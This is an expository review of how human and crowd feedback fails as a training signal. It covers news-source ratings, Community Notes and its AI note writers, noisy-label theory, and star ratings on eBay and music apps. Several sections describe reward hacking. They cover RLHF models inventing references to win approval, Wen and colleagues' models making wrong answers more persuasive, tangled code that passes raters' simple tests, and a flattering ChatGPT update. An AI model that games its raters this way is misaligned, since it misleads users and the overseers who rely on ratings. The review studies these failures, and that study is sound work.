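Crowds do well when most people have at least a faint idea of the right answer. In two experiments reported in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) asked roughly 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sources. With Democrats and Republicans weighted equally, their ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. Heuer and Breiter found similar but weaker agreement between their students' ratings of outlets and those of media researchers.

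Part of this success came from people's general distrust of outlets they had never heard of, since most of the unreliable ones were obscure. Leaving out ratings from people who didn't know a source made the crowd's judgments much worse. According to MIT News, crowd ratings would be good for pushing down false stories but probably less good for agreeing on the best sources. They would also penalise a new outlet that was accurate, and adding raters would not help, because they would not have heard of it either.

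A rating of an outlet is also weak evidence about any one article. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, therefore studied ratings of 207 individual articles that Facebook's systems had picked out, mostly for being popular or possibly misleading. Three fact-checkers researched each article. A crowd of 1,128 Americans each read the headline and opening of 20 articles and rated them on seven questions about accuracy. Half of the crowd also saw the publisher's name.

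When laypeople saw the publisher's name, the average rating from eight of them correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, not significantly different from the 0.62 correlation between fact-checkers. With 22 laypeople, the correlation rose to 0.66, which was significantly higher than 0.62. This comparison favours the crowd a little, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than one fact-checker's ratings. If the three were equally good, a correlation of 0.66 with their average implies about 0.57 with any one of them. That is still impressive for people who read two or three sentences and did no research.

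The crowd's AUC for separating true articles from the rest levelled off at 0.86 with about 26 raters. Adding raters reduces random error, so the remaining error came mostly from mistakes the laypeople shared or from doubt about the right answer. The AUC was 0.90 to 0.92 for articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed, and 0.74 to 0.78 for the others.

These conditions made the raters' task easier. They judged one article at a time, they knew they were judging accuracy, and Facebook had chosen many of the articles because they looked suspicious. A reader who gives a thumbs-up to a long answer with one false sentence in it has none of these advantages.

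### Notes that opponents agree on

Political bias is a systematic error within each camp, but the camps err in opposite directions. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, uses this. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and others rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, named after the feature's original title, describe the calculation. It predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

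μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and i_u is the user's leniency. The product f_u × f_n measures how well the note suits the user's viewpoint, which the algorithm infers from past ratings. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's own helpfulness, and the algorithm displays notes with an i_n of at least 0.40.

Say six people from one camp and three from the other rate two notes. All six find note X helpful and none of the three do. Four of the six find note Y helpful, and so do two of the three. Each note gets six helpful votes out of nine. But for X, the camps average 1 and 0, so viewpoint explains all the variation in the ratings and the shared value is the midpoint, 0.5. For Y, both camps average 0.67, so the shared value is 0.67. The real algorithm widens this gap by penalising the shared value, i_n, five times as heavily as the viewpoint terms,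 so it credits a note with general appeal only when viewpoint cannot account for the ratings.

In a survey of 7,387 Twitter users, people who saw a note chosen this way were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by a simple vote, with at least 84% in favor, reduced agreement by only 22%. Wojcik and colleagues also used this survey to choose among algorithms, which tends to overstate the effect of the one chosen. In a later survey of 15,935 people, the reduction was about 26%, although that survey also included notes that scored too low to be shown publicly.

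The algorithm does not filter out errors that both camps share. The 2022 version also ignored raters whose early ratings matched its provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. This excluded careless raters, but also anyone who was often right when the consensus was wrong. Some readers see a note before the vote is finished. Columbia Journalism Review describes a false note, about a video of a protest, that spread as a screenshot while raters were still judging it.

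### Training models to write notes

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed using ratings from people who disagree to train a note-writing model with a variant of RLHF. A reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a draft note, the Community Notes formula would turn these predictions into a helpfulness score, and that score would be the reward. They warned that a model trained this way might learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, which they call "helpfulness hacking".

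By 2026, X had a system that learns from these ratings and drafts notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how it writes the drafts with two versions of the language model Grok, one further trained on Community Notes data. Other models predict which posts need a note and which drafts people will find helpful. Another monitors incoming ratings and can delete a note after as few as three. People still decide which notes the public sees. In June 2026, the system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, while using only 22% of the ratings.

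So models can clearly learn something from the ratings. But Miller and colleagues don't report how much of the success came from the specially trained Grok and how much from filtering and deletion. They also measure success by the same kind of rating that the system learned from, so a note that fooled raters in both camps would count as a success. They cite a study in which 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but it dates from 2024, before any model was optimized for high ratings. Whether high ratings reflect accuracy matters more as AI writes more of the notes. Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote just over half of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

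Even with tens of thousands of raters, a note's score depends on when it appeared as well as on its quality. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. A smaller share of the AI notes reached helpful status (13% against 18%), but individual raters of every political leaning preferred them. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a higher average score, 0.21 against 0.18. The AI notes usually appeared later and got fewer ratings, a median of 22 against 51, and the algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. A model trained on the raw scores would therefore learn partly from how early each note appeared.

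The shortage of raters is worse when people have to do more than vote. Since February 2026, X has also let contributors suggest changes to AI-drafted notes, which Grok then revises. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,146 versions of these notes. Scores tended to improve with revision, but only 1.8% of the notes reached helpful status, compared with 9.0% of human notes and 14.1% of other AI notes. The median note had five raters. These raters were also more politically polarised than usual and far more active, averaging 936 past ratings each, compared with 252 for people who rated other notes. Suggestions from the most partisan contributors were associated with smaller improvements.

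### When there is no shared right answer

Averaging makes sense only if raters are all trying to measure the same thing, but a film can be excellent for one viewer and dull for another. If half of the audience gives a film five stars and the other half gives it one, the average is three, which is nobody's opinion. Collecting more ratings would make that average more precise without making it any closer to what either group thinks.

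A developer who wants to know one person's taste could instead ask other people to predict it. Lu, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Standing in Your Shoes* (2021) with 16 film viewers and 19 strangers. Each viewer rated and reviewed 15 films they had seen, then rated a set of recommended films. The strangers read the 15 reviews and guessed the viewer's ratings of the recommended films on a five-point scale.

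A stranger's guess exactly matched the viewer's rating 32.9% of the time and came within one point 77.8% of the time. Lu and colleagues consider this encouraging, although always guessing 4 would have matched 31.4% of the ratings, and always guessing 3 would have come within one point of 76.2%. The strangers could partly tell which films a viewer preferred, which is impossible with a constant guess, and their guesses correlated with the viewers' ratings at 0.36. They were worst at identifying films that the viewer disliked, which they tended to rate too high.

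Combining three strangers' guesses raised exact matches only to 35.9%. The guesses correlated with one another at 0.42, slightly more than with the viewer's own ratings, so the strangers shared some wrong ideas about what the viewer would like. From these two correlations, we estimate that combining even an unlimited number of strangers' guesses would give a correlation of only about 0.55 with the viewer's ratings.

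The guesses were more useful for comparing recommenders. Lu and colleagues ranked six recommendation methods by the viewers' own ratings and by the strangers' guesses. The two rankings agreed well, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.77, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Researchers usually test recommenders on films the viewers have already seen, but rankings made that way had a tau of only 0.28 with the ranking from viewers' own ratings. Mistakes about particular films matter less when each method's score is an average over many films and viewers, as long as the mistakes don't favour one method over another.

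## What wrong ratings do to the model trained on them

A crowd label pools several raters' judgements of one item, and training also pools judgements across many similar items. If one rater misses a fabricated story and another catches a similar one, a model trained on both labels can learn that such stories are suspicious. So the main effect of random errors is that training needs more ratings. Errors that raters share are worse because the model learns them too, and training it to earn high ratings can then make those errors more common.

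### How many more labels random errors cost

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) shows when a model can learn to sort items into two classes even though some of the labels are wrong. The paper assumes that raters mislabel each good item with one fixed probability and each bad item with another. If these two probabilities add up to less than one, the model can still learn the right classifier, given enough labels.

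For raters who look for errors, the two probabilities are the false alarm rate and the miss rate, so the condition is that the hit rate must be higher than the false alarm rate. If raters catch 40% of bad items and wrongly flag 10% of good ones, their miss rate is 60% and the two error rates add up to 70%. That is below 100%, so a model can learn from their ratings even though they miss most errors.

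To see why, take a group of similar items of which a share q is bad. The share that the raters flag is

0.4q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.3q

This share rises steadily with q, so items that are more likely to be bad get more flags. The 0.3 is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. It measures how much signal the labels carry, and it would be 1 with perfect raters.

The labels therefore put the items in the right order, but the usual cut-off of 50% is wrong. Even when every item in a group is bad, only 40% of the labels are flags, so a model using that cut-off will call everything good. The cut-off should be 25%, the share of labels that are flags when half of the items are bad. The gamma-ray astronomy paper *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) makes the same point. This kind of mislabelling leaves the AUC unchanged, so the only difficulty is finding the cut-off.

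Natarajan and colleagues also show how to correct for wrong ratings during training. For these raters, one of their methods is equivalent to counting each flag as 3 instead of 1 and each missing flag as −1/3 instead of 0. The average is then 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1/3 = 1 for bad items and 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 0 for good ones, the same as with perfect raters.

But each label now has a larger effect, so chance does too. The difference between a flag and no flag has grown from 1 to 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The main part of the upper limit that Natarajan and colleagues prove for the model's error grows by the same factor. That limit shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so restoring the original guarantee takes (1/0.3)², or about 11, times as many labels.

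The same calculation for other raters, including the people in Nahar and colleagues' study who could dislike fabricated answers, gives:

| Raters | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Signal | Labels needed, compared with perfect raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful raters | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.6 times |
| Dislikes, obvious fabrications | 48% | 10% | 0.38 | 7 times |
| The example above | 40% | 10% | 0.30 | 11 times |
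| Dislikes, subtle fabrications | 28% | 10% | 0.18 | 31 times |
| Nearly blind raters | 15% | 10% | 0.05 | 400 times |
| Blind raters | 10% | 10% | 0 | No number is enough |

These multiples come from a worst-case guarantee, so they are only a rough guide. The multiple can be larger when bad items are rare. If a developer only wants to estimate how common bad items are, they need about 8 times as many labels from the raters in the example as from perfect raters when half of the items are bad, but 24 times as many when one in 20 is. In the second case, the raters wrongly flag nearly five good items for every bad item they catch.

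The corrections also require an estimate of the raters' error rates. In their experiments, Natarajan and colleagues tried different values and kept those that worked best on held-out data. A developer with enough gold items could measure the rates directly.

### Random errors in comparisons between answers

If raters choosing between two answers make random errors and pick the worse one in a share n of comparisons, the signal is 1 − 2n times as strong as it would be with perfect raters. Training then needs 1/(1 − 2n)² times as many comparisons, which is about 3 times as many when 20% of choices are wrong, 25 times at 40%, and 100 times at 45%. At 50%, the choices carry no information.

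Real error rates seem to be high. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites a study in which 19% to 37% of crowd workers' choices were wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates an error rate of 39% for HH-RLHF, a common training set with 321,600 human comparisons. Some of these apparent errors may be honest disagreement, since many comparisons have no objectively right answer.

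Gao and colleagues used simulated raters to measure how much wrong ratings harm a model. They trained a large reward model on real human comparisons and treated its judgements as correct. A smaller language model wrote eight responses to each prompt, either summarising a Reddit post or replying in a conversation. The simulated raters compared the responses in pairs and chose the worse one at a rate the researchers set. The researchers then trained the smaller model on these choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. They used the large reward model to measure how often the trained model's responses were better than the original model's.

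Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong choices lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, another 10 points lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half of the time with 45% noise, but less than half with 50%, so training on random choices made the model worse.

The data-cost rule helps to explain this curve. With a fixed number of comparisons, raising the noise from 10% to 20% is like throwing away 44% of the data, and raising it from 40% to 45% is like throwing away 75%. Some published estimates suggest that raters are wrong in more than a third of their choices. If so, they are close to the point where a small drop in their accuracy does serious damage.

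Gao and colleagues also tried to limit the harm. Holding the model closer to its starting point generally failed and sometimes made the results worse. Removing low-confidence comparisons helped with some types of noise.

The experiment used a model with 770 million parameters, small by current standards, and its "truth" was itself a model trained on imperfect human choices. A more important limitation is that none of the simulated mistakes made raters consistently favour a particular kind of bad response. In one version, raters chose wrongly at a flat rate. In another, they were more likely to be wrong when two responses were close in quality. In the third, Gao and colleagues added random noise to the score of each response. All three did about the same harm at the same error rate.

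Other researchers often simulate mistakes in the same way. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes flipping a random share of the comparisons as standard practice. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulates real raters more closely by varying the chance of a wrong choice from one comparison to another. DPO and a similar method, SimPO, got worse quickly as wrong choices became more common. Methods designed for noisy data deteriorated less, and the paper's own method, which estimates how likely each choice is to be wrong, did best. Its estimates closely matched the true probabilities, which the researchers knew because they had generated the errors themselves. Those probabilities are unknown for real raters, so nobody can check the estimates this way.

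### When raters share a blind spot

The theory of random errors assumes that raters miss every bad item with the same probability, which is rarely true.

Suppose people rate chatbot answers of three types. Some are sound, some contradict themselves, and some cite a study that doesn't exist. Raters notice most of the contradictions. They don't look up the references, so they flag answers with an invented reference only as often as sound ones:

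| Answer | Flagged by raters |
|---|---|
| Sound | 10% |
| Contradicts itself | 60% |
| Cites an invented study | 10% |

A model trained on these flags will learn that contradictions are bad and that invented references are as acceptable as real ones. More labels only increase its confidence in that mistake about references. With 100 labels for answers with invented references, the flagged share has a standard error of 3 percentage points, which leaves some chance that these answers are worse than sound ones. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is 0.3 points and that chance is small.

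The correction for random errors doesn't help either. If the two kinds of bad answer are equally common, the average hit rate is 35% and the false alarm rate is 10%, so the raters pass Natarajan and colleagues' test with a signal of 0.25. To estimate the chance that an answer is bad, a developer would subtract 0.10 from the flagged share and divide by 0.25. Because the average hit rate is wrong for both types, this gives 200% for contradictions, which is impossible, and 0% for invented references.

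Developers generally test a reward model on comparisons held back from training, checking how often it matches the raters' choices. If the raters failed to notice invented references, a reward model that has learned to reproduce their choices will still score well on this test. Only labels from someone who has looked up the references would reveal the mistake.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that when experimenters swapped people's recorded preferences for the opposite ones, many people failed to notice and accepted choices they had never made. AI judges did the same. Asking raters to confirm their own choices may therefore do little to catch mistakes. Standard measures of reward models did not reveal the corrupted labels either.

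### Why training for high ratings makes the problem worse

A classifier trained on wrong ratings can learn to accept the errors that the raters missed. A model trained with RLHF produces the output being rated, so it can also learn to make those errors more often. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns more reward without producing better output.

Whether an error spreads depends on how raters judge the answers that contain it. Suppose raters prefer a sound answer to a self-contradicting one 80% of the time. They also prefer an answer with an invented reference to a sound answer with no reference 60% of the time, because the reference makes it look thorough. If we set the reward for a sound answer to 0, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model gives the self-contradicting answer a reward of −1.39 and the answer with the invented reference +0.41.

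RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by

e^(r/β)

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward, and a smaller β lets the model move further. If 70% of the answers are sound at the start, 25% contradict themselves and 5% have an invented reference, training changes the mixture as follows:

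| Training | Sound | Self-contradicting | Invented reference | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 25% | 5% | −0.33 |
| Gentle (β = 1) | 84% | 7% | 9% | −0.07 |
| Strong (β = 0.2) | 65% | 0% | 35% | 0.14 |
| Very strong (β = 0.1) | 20% | 0% | 80% | 0.33 |

Gentle training removes most of the contradictions, which were the main problem, and raises the share of sound answers from 70% to 84%. After that, few contradictions are left to remove, and the easiest way for the model to gain reward is to invent references. The average reward keeps rising while the share of sound answers collapses, so a developer who watches only the reward will mistakenly think the model is still improving.

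The effect would be much smaller if raters were merely indifferent to invented references. Sound answers and answers with invented references would then earn the same reward, so training would leave the ratio between them at 70 to 5. Even very strong training would produce about 93% sound answers and 7% answers with invented references. The most dangerous errors are therefore those that come with something raters like, such as detail, fluency or a confident tone.

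### Raters who prefer a confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how a confident tone affects raters. They used hidden instructions to make language models answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers then checked the answers for particular kinds of error, including factual ones, and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and colleagues carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

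Leaving out answers in which the model refused the request, the shares with a factual error were:

| Hidden instruction | According to crowd workers | According to Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers had about twice as many factual errors as the cautious ones, but the crowd reported fewer than a third as many in them. Even if every error the crowd flagged was real, it caught at most about 9% of the errors in assertive answers and 57% of those in cautious ones. By the rule for random errors, a developer would need at least 125 times as many of these crowd labels as perfect labels to learn about factual errors in assertive text, but perhaps three times as many for cautious text.

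The cautious answers had fewer true errors partly because they tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels were not strictly unbiased, but they checked much more thoroughly than the crowd did, and a gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for a few doubtful cases to explain.

Answers that sounded more confident also tended to get higher overall scores. Separate groups of workers rated the answers for quality and for assertiveness, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that the tone raised the scores, since good answers may also sound more confident. The hidden instructions give better evidence because the researchers chose them. Answers written under an instruction to be cautious got the lowest quality scores, and those written under an instruction to be assertive scored slightly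 higher than answers written without a special instruction.

Factual errors also didn't lower overall scores enough to make up for this. In a first experiment with 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's text lowered it much less. Finding a false statement takes raters more work than noticing a refusal, which they can see at a glance.

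Asking about factual errors separately didn't fully solve the problem. As a check on attention, some workers saw an answer next to the wrong question. They correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though changing the question doesn't make an answer's statements less true. Their overall impression of an answer seems to have influenced their judgement of its parts.

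If raters reward confidence, RLHF should produce more confident models. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence of this. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality scores, while Cohere's Command 52B was the most modest. But the models differed in many ways besides RLHF, so the comparison can't show what caused the difference. A fair test would compare copies of one model trained with and without RLHF.

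### Did RLHF teach models to mislead people?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. Both tasks had known right answers.

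The researchers used two reward models for the story questions, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general comparisons between chatbot answers. For programming, they observed that people usually checked code by writing two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with people's judgements almost as strongly (0.59) as one person's judgements did with another's (0.63).

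They then recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each story question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes for each program. The raters earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging. Wen and colleagues report the "false positive rate", the share of wrong answers that people accepted, which is the miss rate in the terms used here. They calculated it on questions that both versions had got wrong:

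| Task and reward | Change in approval | Miss rate before RLHF | Miss rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of the answers more often after RLHF, but the answers were hardly more correct. The rate at which they missed wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points for story questions with the specific reward model and by 18.3 points for programming. Less effort doesn't explain the rise, because the readers used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after it.

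The wrong answers had also become harder to recognise. Before RLHF, the model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other. Afterwards, they were more consistent and their made-up evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so raters relied on their own tests, which the code often passed. One program passed all four of a rater's tests but only 27% of the full set.

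For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. These models improved more on the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore seems to have caused most of the damage.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the story task. The training program had cut the stories so short that, in 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the story. Because the model in training usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have identified it, training could only make the model's arguments more persuasive.

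Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model in the original set-up and got a similar result. They then gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the study with human raters, so nobody knows whether the corrected training would still have raised people's miss rate.

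They also tried the newer model and prompts with the cut-off stories. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the model needed the full text to learn the task. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which had been the sign of reward hacking in the original set-up. Changing the model and prompts was therefore enough to remove that sign, so Chandna and colleagues go too far in attributing the reward hacking entirely to the missing text.

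Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's view to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They said cutting texts short is common in public training software, and that they had never instructed the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They described the work as a "model organism", meaning a system built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it.

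The reply is fair on one point, because a reward model that can't check an argument resembles a hurried rater. But the paper presented its method as a standard form of RLHF and didn't mention the cuts or the missing story. A developer who wanted correct answers would normally make sure the model could read the text it was answering questions about.

The critique gives no reason to doubt the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these models after training. The experiment is good evidence that training can make a model's errors more persuasive when the reward can't detect correctness and the model is unlikely to answer correctly, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens in ordinary RLHF, where the reward model usually sees the same text as the model being trained.

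The programming result is more reliable, because the reward closely resembled what raters did and most of the problem descriptions were complete. But the training program cut off about a third of the descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense code. Nobody has repeated this part with the faults corrected.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. The flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is a well-known example of a related problem. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which Fluri also co-wrote, argues more broadly that studies of deception and flattery in AI systems often rest on vague concepts and experiments that don't isolate causes, so people read too much into a model's behaviour.

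### Models that do better than their raters

A model can also become more accurate than the labels it learned from. In one of Natarajan and colleagues' experiments with artificial data, 40% of the training labels were wrong, but their methods produced classifiers that were right more than 88% of the time. Gao and colleagues' language model improved even when 45% of the choices were wrong. Epping and colleagues' networks missed slightly fewer cancer cells than the crowd labels used to train them.

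This is possible because a model doesn't have to memorise each label. If 1,000 answers contain the same kind of contradiction and raters flag 600 of them at random, no simple rule separates the 600 from the other 400, so a model that learns general patterns will treat all 1,000 alike. If the cut-off is in the right place, it will flag them all, including the 400 that the raters missed. A model flexible enough to memorise individual labels loses some of this advantage. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* warns that reward models tend to memorise wrong preferences.

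But beating the raters on average doesn't mean that the model has overcome their blind spots. In the example with invented references, raters flag 60% of contradictions, 10% of invented references and 10% of sound answers. A model trained on enough of these labels, with a cut-off of 35%, would flag every contradiction and nothing else:

| | Raters | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions caught | 60% | 100% |
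| Invented references caught | 10% | 0% |
| All bad answers caught | 35% | 50% |
| Sound answers wrongly flagged | 10% | 0% |

The model catches more bad answers than its raters and raises fewer false alarms, but it accepts every invented reference, including those a few raters flagged. A developer who looked only at the last two rows would think the model was better than its raters in every way.

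A more capable model might do better. Large language models learn a great deal about the world before anyone rates their answers, so such a model may already be able to recognise an invented reference. If it learns from the flagged contradictions that it should avoid mistakes in general, it might stop inventing references too, even though its raters never objected to them. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation when the supervisor is weaker than the model it trains.

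But the ratings also fit a second rule, which is to avoid whatever raters object to. The two rules agree on contradictions but differ on invented references, where the second rule predicts the ratings better because it also predicts what the raters will miss. A model trained on few ratings might learn either rule, depending on what it learned earlier. Each additional rating that approves an invented reference is evidence for the second rule, which is the wrong one.

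## Feedback from live users: stars, thumbs and clicks

Most of the raters described so far had instructions, and many were paid. Companies can collect far more feedback from ordinary users, who are busy shopping, listening to music or asking a chatbot for help. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) describes an early test that used feedback from eBay shoppers to train a translation system. The shoppers' star ratings were useless, but the words they typed into the search box helped a little.

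### Star ratings of translated product titles

eBay translates product titles for shoppers who read another language. On its Spanish site, a shopper who moved the mouse over a title saw the English original and a row of five stars for rating the translation. Shoppers gave about 148,000 ratings to 69,412 titles, and half of the titles had five stars. Only 34% of titles had more than one rating, so for the other two-thirds, the score was a single person's opinion.

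To check the ratings, Kreutzer and colleagues asked three bilingual experts to rate 1,000 of the translations. The experts' average ratings were essentially uncorrelated with the shoppers' (a correlation of −0.05). The experts also agreed only weakly with one another (a kappa of 0.12).

Disagreement among the experts can't explain a correlation of about zero. Disagreement this large does make their average a poor measure of quality, so even accurate shoppers would not match it closely. But if we treat 0.12 as the correlation between two experts, the average of three should still correlate at about 0.54 with a perfect measure of quality. With 1,000 titles, even a much weaker correlation would have been visible.

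Three other annotators had the easier task of agreeing or disagreeing with 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings. By majority vote they agreed with 42.3%, tending to accept the high ratings and reject the low ones. For example, shoppers gave one star to the title of a packet of bean seeds that experts rated at 4.66. The sample was balanced, so it probably contained a larger share of low ratings than the full set, and agreement across the full set may have been higher. But the low ratings were the least trustworthy, and those are the ones a developer most needs to find bad translations.

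Shoppers may have been rating something else, such as the photograph, the product or their experience with the seller. Some may have given false ratings on purpose. eBay never told shoppers what each number of stars meant, while the experts had definitions that put accurate information ahead of good style.

Kreutzer and colleagues then tried to improve a translation model that had not been trained on product titles. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores the overlap between a machine translation and a reference translation from 0 to 100. The model started at 28.38. Training it to favour translations with more stars gave 28.19, as did training it with the stars randomly reassigned to other translations, so the real stars were no more useful than random ones.

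Another method added a reward model trained on the star ratings, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with shoppers' actual ratings. Training with this reward model raised the translations' predicted ratings but hardly changed the BLEU score (28.41), because the reward model greatly overrated translations with major faults.

A simpler approach, training the model to imitate rated translations, worked much better, but the stars contributed nothing to the improvement. BLEU rose to 34.35 when the researchers used only translations with five stars, to 34.16 with a random selection of the same size, and to 34.47 with every rated translation. These three results do not differ significantly. The model had improved by seeing how eBay's existing system translated product titles. A developer who tried only the five-star version would have wrongly credited the shoppers' ratings with a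 gain of six points.

### Learning from the words in a search

The same shoppers also gave feedback without meaning to. When someone searches eBay in Spanish, the site translates the query into English, finds matching products and shows their titles in Spanish. If the shopper clicks on a title, eBay has a record of the query in the shopper's own words and the translated title of a product they wanted to look at.

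One shopper searched for "candado bicicleta", a bicycle lock. The system translated "candado" as "lock", but when it translated the product's title back into Spanish, it chose "cerradura", a different word for a lock. The title therefore contained only one of the shopper's two words. Kreutzer and colleagues turned this into a reward for each word w of a translation, given the query q:

match(w, q) = 1 if w is in q, and 0 otherwise

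They also counted near matches, to allow for the way people spell in searches. Rewarding only these matches would have taught the model to repeat the query and write nothing else, so they combined the reward with ordinary training on the clicked translations. They removed searches in which the query had probably been mistranslated, which left 164,065 clicked titles, 15% of the original number.

| Training | BLEU | Query words found in the title |
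|---|---|---|
| No product titles | 28.38 | 46.0% |
| All rated titles, ignoring the stars | 34.47 | 62.9% |
| All clicked titles, ignoring the query | 34.39 | 63.2% |
| Clicked titles plus the word reward | 34.52 | 68.1% |

Most of the improvement again came from seeing product titles. The word reward added a statistically significant but tiny 0.13 points of BLEU, and raised the rate of matching query words by about 5 percentage points. (The paper's text puts the total gain in matching words at 12 points, but its own figures give 22.) Still, the trained model used shoppers' words more often than eBay's existing system, whose rate was 65.3%, even though it had learned from that system's translations.

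Some of this gain was to be expected, because the researchers measured the same thing they had rewarded. It still helps a shopper who looks for "candado" in a list of titles.

The queries probably worked better than the stars because shoppers wanted to find a product and so had a reason to choose their words carefully. They wrote the query before they saw the translation, so neither its fluency nor the photograph could influence them. The reward also applied to single words, while a star rating covers a whole title. However, a query covers only a few words of the title, so a translation that used "candado" but got the size of the lock wrong would lose no reward.

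### Who rates, and what their ratings mean

eBay's stars had several problems at once. Other researchers have measured some of these separately, mostly with films and music.

Few people respond when a site asks for their opinion, and those who do are not a random sample. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, studied homepage prompts on MovieLens, the film site whose users rated sets of five films in an earlier experiment. The site asked members whether they had seen a particular film and, if not, how they expected to rate it. Members ignored 98.8% of the 3.0 million prompts.

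The members who answered were also far more likely to rate a film later if they expected to like it. They rated 10.2% of the films they had expected to give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they had expected to give one. Suppose 100 members expect to give a film five stars, 900 expect to give it one, and all of them are right. At those rates, about ten of the first group and five of the second will rate the film. Its average will be about 3.6 stars, whereas it would be 1.4 if all 1,000 members rated it.

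Much of this happens because people don't watch films they expect to dislike. That does little harm if a site uses the ratings only to check whether a film pleases the people who choose it, but it matters more when a recommender uses them to suggest the film to everyone else.

People also use the same scale differently. Shahout, Peisakhovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems*, examined Piki, a music app that plays 30-second clips. Users must choose "dislike", "like" or "super-like" before they can hear the next clip, so they can't rate only the songs they feel strongly about. Even so, a rating depended more on the user than on the song. It rose by 0.28 for each standard-deviation increase in the user's average rating of other songs, but by only 0.11 for each standard-deviation increase in other users' average rating of the song.

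These figures come from a period when Piki delayed its rating buttons, showing "dislike" after 3 seconds, "like" after 6 and "super-like" after 12. Before the delays, some users had liked every song they heard, and a user's own average mattered about four times as much as the song's. Afterwards, users became pickier and more alike, and the ratio fell to about 2.4.

Shahout and colleagues also report a randomised experiment in which the "like" button appeared after 3, 6 or 9 seconds. When users had to wait longer, they gave fewer likes but more super-likes, presumably because someone who has waited 9 seconds doesn't mind waiting another three. Super-likes therefore partly reflect when the app shows its buttons.

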